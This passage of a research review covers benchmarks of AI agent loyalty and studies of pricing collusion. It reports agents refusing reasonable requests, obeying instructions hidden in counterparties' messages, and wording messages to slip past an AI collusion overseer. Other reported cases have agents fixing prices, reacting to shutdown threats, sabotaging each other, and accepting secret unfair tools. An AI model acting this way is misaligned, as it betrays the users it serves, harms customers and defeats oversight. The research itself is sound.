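Liu ran 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,435 of the scenarios. Their success rates ranged from 6 to 75 percent. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92 percent, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the test worked. The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48 percent of these involved at least one breach. Models that closed more deals were generally more faithful, so the deal rate is a reasonable way to rank models. But it is a poor guide to whether a model was faithful in a given deal.

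In some scenarios the principal tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements the models reached after that, 13 percent met the old limit but not the new one, the same mistake the purchasing agent made in the server hardware example. A script plays the counterparty in Liu's test, so the test can show disloyalty but not coordination. It also leaves out the largest open models and all proprietary ones, so the best commercial agents may do better.

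### Giving away the reservation price

If the traveller's agent reveals her limit of 200 dollars, the hotel can ask for exactly that and refuse to go lower, as Liu's scripted counterparty does. The rule-based program, which never revealed its principal's limit, captured an average of 0.70 of the available gain, where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best a faithful agent could get. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the gain fell to zero.

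He then made the same change to the first message of two language models. In cases where both versions ended in a deal and the model had not already revealed its limit, one model lost 0.30 of the gain with the added sentence and the other lost 0.32. Models often reveal their limits unprompted. In one scenario, an internet company offered a customer a credit of $140. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint if she got less than $145, and the company gave her $145.

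The 17 models revealed their limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one revealed it more often than they accepted terms that violated it. An agent can therefore obey its limit and still lose everything its principal could have gained by bargaining. The scripted counterparty is harsher than today's language models, which, as Liu notes, often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. But a seller could use a few lines of code to hold the price at a limit its agent had discovered.

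*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests for a wider range of failures, using a benchmark called PrincipalBench that covers six types. Li has a commercial interest in the subject because he works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that disputes bills by phone. Most of the examples below come from the sale of a used car whose owner wants $15,000 but would secretly accept $12,000.

| Failure type | What the agent does | Example |
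|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals a private fact | Tells the buyer that the owner would take 12,000 dollars |
| Capitulation | Gives up its principal's position under pressure | Accepts 11,500 dollars when the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | Weakens its principal's position without stating a fact | Says the owner seems keen to sell |
| Authoring | Puts the leak or concession in a document | Writes the lower price into the advertisement |
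| Moderation | Reveals a third party's confidential information | Names the other witnesses to an incident |
| Sanity | Refuses its own principal's reasonable request | Won't summarise the owner's notes for her |

Because of the last type, an agent can't score well by refusing everything. Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 core tasks under three sets of instructions. Nine models failed their principals in fewer than 20 percent of runs, three failed in 54 to 75 percent, and one fell in between. The worst three rarely leaked anything and failed mainly by refusing reasonable requests, so a test that counted only leaks would have made them look the most loyal.

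According to Li and Shi, the agents give way readily because of how developers train chatbots. Training on people's ratings of replies tends to reward deferring to whoever is speaking, which is normally the person the chatbot serves but in a negotiation is the other side. This deference may be another stand-in for payment, and it costs the seller nothing, because the seller only has to ask. In some of Liu's scenarios, the counterparty's message also contains a hidden instruction to the agent, such as to accept the offer or hand over identity details. Agents complied in 5 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the model. Tirole's condition is of little use here, since a larger reward for loyalty does nothing if the agent never weighs the two sides' offers, so the vendor has to change the agent's behaviour.

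In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do that by building a set of 10,298 examples in which an agent either deals with an opponent who wants private information or makes a decision after seeing manipulative material. To measure leaks, a second model reads the agent's reply without access to the principal's private record and tries to reconstruct the private facts. The leakage score is the share it recovers, with more damaging facts weighted more heavily. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 19 percent. Among the small open models, Qwen3-4B scored 58 percent and Llama-3.1-8B scored 37 percent. In the manipulation tests, which used material such as fabricated endorsements and false urgency, Claude Opus 4.8 made the decision that the genuine evidence supported in 88 percent of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 84 percent.

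Huang and colleagues then trained small models by rewarding progress on the task and penalizing each leak. Llama-3.1-8B's leakage score dropped from 37 to under 6 percent, and its replies became slightly more useful. Qwen3-4B's overall failure rate on PrincipalBench fell from 42 to 12 percent after training, mainly because it refused fewer reasonable requests. It also leaked slightly less.

This matters because Li and Shi had argued that agents face a structural trade-off between leaks and refusals, in which reducing either one increases the other. The result comes from one small model that already refused often, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the trade-off isn't a hard limit. If vendors can train this kind of disloyalty out of their agents, much will depend on their incentive to do so, which is weaker for a vendor that earns fees from the other side.

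Neither study shows coordination. In both, the opponents try to extract information or concessions from the agent, and the tests don't check whether the opponents offer anything in return. To test for collusion, an experimenter would have to put an agent on each side, give them something to trade besides the price, and check whether the buyer's agent gives up its limit more often when it gets something back. Evidence from real deals will be harder to find, because private bargaining leaves few public traces.

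Sellers may also learn a customer's limit without her agent revealing it in the negotiation. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices, because agents get more data and more trust. If the vendor sells what its agent has learned about the traveller, the hotel could know her limit before the bargaining starts. A confidentiality test that examines only the agent's messages would miss such a side deal between the hotel and the vendor.

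### Exploiting a shopping agent's biases

Many shopping agents choose from a list without bargaining, and a product's position on the list affects their choice. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product from the top half of the list 77 percent of the time. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) cites this result and simulates a market where a platform and its sellers both learn to profit from such biases. He calls the collusion vertical because the platform and the sellers operate at different levels of the market and don't compete with each other.

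The simulated market has six sellers, whose products range from good to poor. The platform decides how much weight its ranking gives to quality and to sellers' bids for a prominent place, which products get a badge such as "Top Pick", and whether to display a decoy that makes another product look better. Sellers decide how much to bid and how aggressively to word their descriptions. All of them use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. The shopper is a formula rather than a language model. It scores each product on quality, price, position, badge and description, and usually picks a high-scoring one. Affonso ran each version of the market 100 times for 20,000 rounds and measured consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

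| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, consumers lose more than twice the 17.4 percent they would lose if the two effects simply added up. Affonso attributes the extra loss to the ranking, which determines which sellers benefit from promotion. Better products earn more per sale in this market, so their sellers can afford more promotion, which helps consumers as long as the platform ranks by quality. Once the platform sells its top positions, sellers of poor products can buy them.

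He also fixed the weight on bids and let only the sellers learn. Their learning helped consumers slightly at every weight he tried up to two thirds, but it reduced consumer surplus by 69 percent when the ranking depended on bids alone. A regulator who trusted this model would therefore watch the platform's ranking before the sellers' descriptions.

The word "collusion" fits this poorly. Affonso writes that the platform and the sellers neither observe nor respond to each other's strategies. His set-up gives every learner the recent average levels of bidding and manipulation, so they could respond to one another, but he doesn't test whether they do. More importantly, the sellers' profits fall, whereas collusion as defined earlier requires the participants to gain together. The shopping agent gains nothing either and makes no concessions. It is easy to exploit, but the simulation doesn't show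 it coordinating with the other side.

The size of the harm also depends heavily on the formula used to model the shopper. First place in the ranking adds 1.30 to a product's score, while in Affonso's numbers the best product scores only about 0.05 higher than the worst on quality and price alone. A shopper with these weights and no biases would choose almost at random and get a surplus of about 0.14, which is less than the biased shopper gets in the exploited market. The biased shopper does well in the fair market because an honest platform ranks the best product first, so most of the 37 percent loss comes from losing that honest ranking.

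Affonso tested a shopper that puts three times as much weight on quality. The extra harm from joint learning, beyond the sum of the separate effects, fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6. When he removed the biases, it was only 0.7 points, which he takes as confirmation that the biases cause the extra harm. But if the unbiased shopper kept the original weights on quality and price, it was hard to exploit mainly because it barely distinguished good products from bad ones.

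## Conditions that let sellers' agents keep prices high without an agreement

Unlike the platform and sellers in Affonso's simulation, the four drill shops need to respond to one another, because each sees the others' prices every morning. Any shop would gain by undercutting the others today, but they can punish it tomorrow. Whether a high price survives without an agreement depends largely on how that gain compares with the later loss.

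### How much the future has to count

Let π_C be a seller's profit per round while everyone charges the high price, π_D its profit in the round when it undercuts, π_N its profit at the Nash price, and δ its discount factor. If all the sellers follow grim trigger, a seller that never undercuts earns π_C in every round, which is worth

$$\pi_C + \delta\pi_C + \delta^2\pi_C + \dots = \frac{\pi_C}{1-\delta}$$

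A seller that undercuts earns π_D once and π_N in every later round:

$$\pi_D + \frac{\delta\,\pi_N}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that the first is at least as large as the second when

$$\delta \geq \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_N}$$

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. It equals a seller's gain from cutting its price, divided by the sum of that gain and the seller's resulting loss per later round.

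In the drill market, π_C is 0.201 and π_N is 0.0815. When the other three shops charge 2.05, the most profitable undercut is a price of about 1.60, which earns 0.355. The critical discount factor is (0.355 − 0.201) / (0.355 − 0.0815), or about 0.56. This and the other thresholds below are the report's own calculations from the demand formula. Keppo and colleagues use the same formula but allow only two prices, so a seller who undercuts must drop to the Nash price. In the drill market, that would earn only 0.27 and give a threshold of 0.36, which understates the incentive to undercut.

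Most businesses can easily meet a threshold of 0.56. For a firm that values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, undercutting would become profitable only if about five and a half years passed between price changes. Taken literally, the formula implies cartel prices in almost every market with four sellers, so something else must usually prevent them.

One obstacle is that a permanent price war is an extreme threat. If the shops instead return to 2.05 after two rounds at the Nash price, the threshold discount factor rises to 0.74. One round of punishment would not deter a cut, because a shop gains 0.15 by undercutting and loses only 0.12 in the next round. The discount factor also has to account for the chance that the market will change before the punishment arrives. A price war is little threat to a shop that may close next month, or to a manager whose bonus depends on this week's sales.

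Adding sellers raises the threshold:

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 2.23 | 0.75 |

With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the customers at the high price and can take more of them from rivals by undercutting. Sellers must therefore be more patient to keep the price high, but the patience required rises slowly with their number, and ten patient sellers could still maintain the monopoly price in theory.

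Sellers can sustain a moderate overcharge much more easily than a full monopoly price. If the four shops settle on 1.60, a shop earns 0.143 by keeping to that price and 0.164 by making the best undercut, and the threshold is only 0.26. As the first section showed, a price of 1.60 gives the shops about half of the extra profit a monopoly would make.

### Seeing a price cut and finding a common price

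The calculation assumes that rivals see a cut and respond in the next round. If they take several rounds to respond, the undercutting shop earns 0.355 in each of them, and δ raised to that number of rounds has to reach 0.56. If prices change daily, a week's delay raises the threshold for δ to 0.92 and a month's delay raises it to 0.98. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes removes this delay.

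Rivals may also miss a cut altogether. Keppo and colleagues extend the formula to this case by multiplying the later loss by ρ, the probability that the rival detects the cut:

$$\delta \geq \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_C+\rho\,(\pi_C-\pi_N)}$$

The threshold is 0.72 if the drill shops notice half of all price cuts, and it rises to 0.93 if they notice only one in ten. Secret discounts and personalized prices therefore make a high price harder to maintain. Public price lists make it easier, although they also help customers compare shops.

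Frequent repricing helps keep prices high because rivals can respond to a price cut sooner. A shop that reprices hourly gains only an hour of extra sales from a cut if its rivals respond in the next hour. Frequent repricing does little, though, if the shops check each other's prices only once a month.

The formula also assumes that the sellers have already found a price to hold. In practice, four shops that cannot talk have to settle on the same price out of many. A round number or last year's price can help. One shop can also raise its price first and wait for the others to follow, but it earns less while it waits. A drill shop that charges 2.05 while its three rivals stay at 1.33 earns 0.02 a round instead of 0.08. If the rivals follow, it earns 0.12 a round more than the competitive profit, so one round at the high price makes up for two rounds of waiting. The attempt is a serious risk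 for an owner who changes prices once a season, but much less of one for an agent that reprices every few minutes and can try it within an hour.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Economists used to ask whether software could meet these conditions without being designed to. Calvano and colleagues gave the best-known answer in 2020. They put two Q-learning sellers in the two-seller version of the drill market, each with 15 possible prices and a memory of the last round. The sellers tried prices at random at first, then less often as they learned. They weren't programmed to cooperate, but they ended up with about 85 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both prices rose again. The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment.

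Other economists think the high prices come from poor exploration, because the sellers stop trying most combinations of prices as random trials become rare. In the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, most sellers had missed a more profitable strategy. The researchers also tried a finer set of 200 prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training. The sellers had more to explore, and the price increase shrank from 64 percent to 23 percent of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices.

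A related explanation is that sellers happen to experiment at the same time. If both raise their prices together, each sees good profits and attributes them to its own price, although they also depended on the other seller's price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites work in which such correlated experiments produce high prices when profits have little random noise.

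Calvano and colleagues can reasonably reply that their sellers colluded less when the discount factor was lowered, as the formula predicts. A later paper of theirs gives this as one reason to call the collusion genuine. But a seller that had learned how punishment works ought to avoid undercutting a rival that punishes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their trained sellers with an opponent that followed grim trigger and started at the cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the sellers had undercut it and set off a permanent price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote punishing strategies by hand in the same format the sellers use, so the format did not prevent the sellers from learning one.

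Q-learning is also impractical for live pricing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that Calvano's sellers needed about a million rounds to settle, while German petrol prices change about once an hour. At that rate, learning would take 114 years. The paper also finds that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in the same market, though only in some runs.

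A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the algorithm would then face a rival it had not trained against. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their sellers, the share of extra profit fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent before further learning restored part of it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off, prices fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way to the monopoly level.

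### Language models and the wording of their instructions

Language models already have general knowledge of business and need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in Calvano's two-seller market. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their competitor was a computer, and they could not send messages.

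Every agent's main task was to maximise the user's long-run profit. The researchers added one of two endings to the instructions. The first repeated that profit was the goal and warned against actions that would undermine it. The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times, for 300 rounds each time.

Both wordings led to prices above the Nash level. The wording that stressed profit produced clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and joint profits close to a monopoly's. When the researchers asked, agents with the profit wording also answered that a lower price would sell more, so the difference didn't come from what the agents knew. An owner could easily choose either ending without thinking about competition.

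To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for mentions of price wars. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned one, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. They then went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly margin. When they used sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by about the same amount. The swap also erased the agent's other notes, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the missing notes can't easily explain both the rise and the fall.

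The agents also responded to each other's prices. With the profit wording, when a rival's price was a dollar lower, an agent's own price was about 10 cents lower in the next round, and the change faded over several rounds. With the other wording, it was 2 cents lower. This is consistent with reward and punishment, as Fish and colleagues say, but the punishment is mild. The most profitable one-round cut from the monopoly price in this market gains a seller about 0.07. If the rival responded to that cut at the average rate, the response would cost the seller only about 0.03. A larger cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the average suggests. Otherwise, the agents' expectation of a price war does more to protect the high price than any price war they would actually start.

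In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results hold with GPT-5.2 as well as the older GPT-4, and also when demand is noisy or one seller's product is better.

In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, software engineers Jain and Kiran (2025) ran a similar test with Google's Gemini, in which two firms chose how much of two products to make. With instructions about efficient production, each firm specialised in a different product after two rounds. With instructions to dominate and undercut the competitor, they had only partly specialised after five. The test was informal, with ten rounds per version, and dividing up products can lower costs in real life. Still, the result is consistent with Fish and colleagues' finding that neutral business language is no protection.

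Explicitly telling agents to avoid collusion works much better, though it may lower prices too far. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, without explaining how to follow it, two patient agents lowered their price from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the unit cost of 1 and far below the Nash price of 1.47. At that price, each would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit. Few owners would accept that, and a regulator would have trouble checking whether they had given the instruction.

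### Sellers that differ from one another

Keppo and colleagues ran the most direct test of the conditions in the formula, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a discount factor of 0. Each set-up ran ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

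| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | Never |
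| One large and one small model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never |

Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the last round, so the average was probably higher.

As the theory predicts, agents keep prices higher when they are patient and can see their rivals' prices. In one run with unequal data, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other tried raising its price, got no response, and settled on 1.55 to take some of the first agent's customers. Prices still stayed above the competitive level. Grim trigger does not explain this, because a seller with a discount factor of 0 should take any profitable price cut.

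The figures for three, four and five sellers need correcting because Keppo and colleagues compare them all with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, as the earlier table shows. Compared with the correct Nash prices, prices were 46 percent too high with three sellers, 23 percent with four and at least 15 percent with five, rather than the published 3 percent. Prices still fall from three sellers to five, but four sellers overcharged by about as much as two.

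Three sellers settled on 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price in this market. It is also a round number, which may have made it easier for the agents to converge on. To guard against language models favouring particular numbers, Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs.

A difference in model size did little to lower prices. When the researchers paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices took more than twice as long to settle but ended up almost as high. In one run, the two found a common price because the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. Both models come from the same family, so we can infer little from the result about models from different providers.

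Keppo and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that mixing types of algorithm breaks up collusion, because a Q-learner cannot interpret a language model's attempts to cooperate. A simpler explanation is that each Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner, and sellers trained this way lose most of their coordination with any new partner, including another Q-learner. Showing that the mix itself matters would require a Q-learner trained alongside the language model.

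The results for GPT-5-mini, the closed model in their robustness tests, give less reason to hope that differences between sellers will undermine collusion. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, a patient and a short-sighted agent charged 2.00, and a pair with unequal data charged 2.09. Keppo and colleagues see the same pattern as before because prices were lower when the sellers differed, but all three pairs charged more than the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers in each pair charged the average, the identical patient agents would capture only about 14 percent of the extra profit because their high prices would lose them so many customers. The mixed pairs would capture about 96 and 83 percent, so the differences would have brought the sellers closer to the profits of a well-run cartel. Each set-up had only five runs, so the exact figures may not hold up.

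A broader weakness is that nobody forced a price cut in these runs, so they don't establish how the agents would have responded to undercutting. They show only where prices settled and samples of the agents' reasoning.

### Runs in which prices fell

Keystone, a consultancy, repeated the experiment of Fish and colleagues with different models and got the opposite result. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues used the profit wording and ran GPT-4o and o3-mini eight times each, for 3,000 rounds per run. The agents tried various prices and then lowered them towards the Nash level. The o3-mini agents reached that level in 500 to 700 rounds. The GPT-4o agents took longer and sometimes had not settled by the end.

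The later results with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, both newer than o3-mini, don't fit Bagaria and colleagues' suggestion that smarter models react to rivals faster and so compete prices down. GPT-4o's results are hard to interpret because it found the best price in only a third of runs when it had the market to itself. An agent that cannot price well alone may end up at any price when it has a competitor. The o3-mini results are stronger evidence because those agents always found the best price alone.

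The length of the runs is a more plausible explanation. Fish and colleagues stopped after 300 rounds, and Keppo and colleagues stopped once prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds. Neither study would have detected a high price that held for 300 rounds and then gradually fell over the next 400. A fair comparison would run the newer models for 3,000 rounds with the same wording, but no one seems to have done that. Even if high prices eventually fall, buyers still pay them for a long time. If sellers set prices once a day, 500 to 700 rounds take between 16 months and two years.

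Keystone published its results in a blog post without detailed data and describes them as small in scale. They still show that high prices do not always emerge, even with a prompt that produced near-monopoly profits elsewhere.

### Removing the incentive or replacing a partner

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), a study of language models in a different setting, gives some reason to doubt that a change in incentives would stop sellers who keep prices high only because it pays. Two agents checked computer code and then judged each other's work. A rule allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. The log never fit in the short messages the agents could exchange, so following the rule meant always rejecting. But the agents earned points for judging the work correctly, which usually meant accepting it. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both accepted.

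This differs from collusion as defined earlier because the agents have no separate principals and no customer to overcharge. Cahyono also grants that accepting a summary is a reasonable response to an impossible rule. The agents' behavior after that reason was gone is more interesting. Cahyono saved 15 pairs of agents for each of three models once they had formed the habit, then restarted the same pairs under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted.

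| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward stops, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct judgement, so the agents no longer gained by accepting. Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted. The reward was therefore needed to start the habit, but the agents' record of past rounds kept it going.

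When one agent was replaced and the reward was removed, the newcomer always followed the rule, but its partner still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the reward remained, both agents soon accepted unverified work again. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, this habit appeared within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with one experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. By contrast, a trained Q-learner loses most of what it has learned when paired with a new partner. The most reliable fix was to let the complete logs through, after which the agents caught nearly all the faulty work the researcher had planted.

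After months of high prices, a pricing agent might therefore carry on as before even if its owner changes its instructions. Keppo's short-sighted agents don't settle this, because they were short-sighted from the start and had no history of high prices to follow. Cahyono tried to test it with GPT-6-Luna, using the market and profit wording of Fish and colleagues. Collusion formed in three of five markets. Replacing one seller disrupted it, but only because the new seller opened above the monopoly price. Because there was no competitive starting point to return to, the pilot could not show whether collusion had survived.

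### Petrol stations in Germany

All of this evidence comes from simulations. The best-known field study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, in which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of buyers, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that the software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted it.

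If the software had only been better at reading demand, a station without competitors should have gained too, so the result suggests that the software weakened competition. Petrol also fits the conditions well. A driver usually has a few stations nearby, the product is almost the same everywhere, and German stations must report price changes to a public authority, so rivals can see a cut within minutes.

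The study cannot show how the prices went up, because the researchers did not see the programs or know which product each station used. High margins could come from punishment, poor learning or a shared supplier. The study also provides little evidence about language models, which were not used to set petrol prices in 2017. A language model might find a high price faster than that software did, or it might undercut more readily when its instructions mention sales.

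Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, as companies that have begun to use generative AI in pricing. According to Keppo and colleagues, such deployments are too recent to have produced public data on a useful scale. Fish and colleagues also cite a study in which firms that adopted AI pricing saw their markups grow faster, though such firms may differ from others in many ways.

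## Agreements that agents reach by talking

Pricing software at a petrol station can only respond to its rivals' prices. Agents built on language models can also write to each other. A drill shop's agent can propose 2.05 in a message and keep charging 1.33 until the other three agree, so the shop doesn't lose sales by raising its price first and waiting for them to follow. The message also names the price, so the others don't have to guess it.

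Agents can also use messages to make threats and explain their actions. A shop can warn rivals how it will punish undercutting, which they could otherwise learn only by undercutting it. A shop that cuts its price to clear old stock can tell the others why, which may prevent a price war.

A promise doesn't change what anyone earns, though, so undercutting is as tempting as before. Economists call such messages cheap talk. The critical discount factor stays at 0.56, so talking helps the shops find a high price more than it helps them keep it. Talking can even make cheating more profitable, because a shop can persuade its rivals to raise their prices and then undercut them.

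The main difference for an investigator is that shops that agree in writing leave a record of the agreement, whereas shops that reach a price of 2.05 by watching each other leave only their prices. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) thinks existing competition law could fairly easily cover agents that communicate directly. Even a complete record may not reveal an agreement, because researchers have shown that agents can hide coordination in ordinary-looking text.

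### Sellers in a metals auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared markets with and without a message channel. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 to a buyer. In each round, every seller could name an asking price and every buyer could name a bid, and the market matched the lowest asks with the highest bids. If a buyer bid 94 and a seller asked 92, they traded at 93. Each agent could trade one lot per round, so a session could produce at most 150 trades.

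In ten sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in another ten they could not. Each seller had instructions to maximise its own company's profit, with no suggestion that it use the messages to coordinate. All the sellers ran on GPT-4.1. A second model read their private reasoning and rated how far they were trying to coordinate.

Sellers that could message each other tried to coordinate more than sellers that could not. Their asking prices moved closer together, and the average stayed above 90 dollars, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive level. Without messages, asking prices were above that level only in the first ten rounds. Further sessions added an overseer, pressure from the seller's chief executive, or both.

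| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The estimates in the last column are total profit divided by the average margin. They suggest that sellers with a message channel charged about 3 dollars more and sold about half as many lots. The buyers' combined gain fell from roughly 980 dollars to 410, mostly because fewer trades took place. The sellers seem to have lost too, which makes this look more like a shared failure than successful collusion. But profits varied so much between sessions that the sellers' apparent loss could be due to chance, and the sellers that could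 talk were earning more from their high prices towards the end.

The benchmark of 90 dollars is also somewhat arbitrary, because any price between 80 and 100 lets all five buyers and five sellers trade, and 90 is the midpoint. The differences between the rows are more informative than each row's distance from 90.

The overseer was another AI agent, which read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. Sellers had been told they would lose their trading licence if it caught them colluding, but they still began by discussing prices openly. The overseer's worst score triggered a five-character limit on all messages for the rest of the session. Prices then ended up close to those in the sessions without messages, so the limit may have mattered more than the warning. Some sellers also planned their wording to satisfy the overseer.

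The chief executive's message told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission an agent that did not keep healthy margins. Prices rose to about 96 dollars, with or without the overseer. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers put pleasing their boss ahead of avoiding punishment, but acknowledge that each seller may have become reluctant to lower its price, whatever the others did. That seems plausible to me, since the message rewarded a high price per trade and not total profit. If so, the agents were following a badly chosen target.

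### Faster agreement, and a separate case of sabotage

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. More recent agents can agree quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, apparently all copies of Claude. Each had a wholesale cost of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. Anthropic gave them a private channel, and in the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

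Anthropic then removed the direct channels. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading them off a public board. So they didn't need messages to coordinate, although they may have matched partly because copies of one model often make the same choice independently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of a software project. Anthropic gives no average prices for the game, so it is hard to tell how much the direct channels added to prices.

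Agents that can talk to each other don't always cooperate. When Anthropic's agents could talk while playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

Anthropic reported sabotage alongside the price-fixing, but it occurred in a separate experiment without prices. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work.

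Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents agreed to test whose version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

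Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the case of the traveller and the hotel, because the agents had conflicting instructions and settled the conflict among themselves. Their settlement probably isn't collusion, since endless sabotage would have served none of the users. But in the runs with a contest, the agents decided which user would get what they wanted, which loyal agents should have left to the users.

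### Accepting a secret advantage

Agrawal et al. and Anthropic gave their agents a channel, but *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) let agents choose whether to have one. The paper used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players compete to collect apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans a shared river.

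One player is offered a secret tool, either a private message channel or strategic hints that only it and a partner will see. If it accepts, it chooses the partner, who gets a separate invitation. The tool works only if both accept, and neither loses anything by refusing.

The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the 12 models in the main test still accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then offered the same tools but changed the description. The table shows how often five of the models accepted the message channel.

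| How the offer described the channel | Mistral-7B | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair (standard offer) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Private and exclusive, in neutral words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Standard offer, without naming the game's designer as its source | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard offer, without the word "unfair" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
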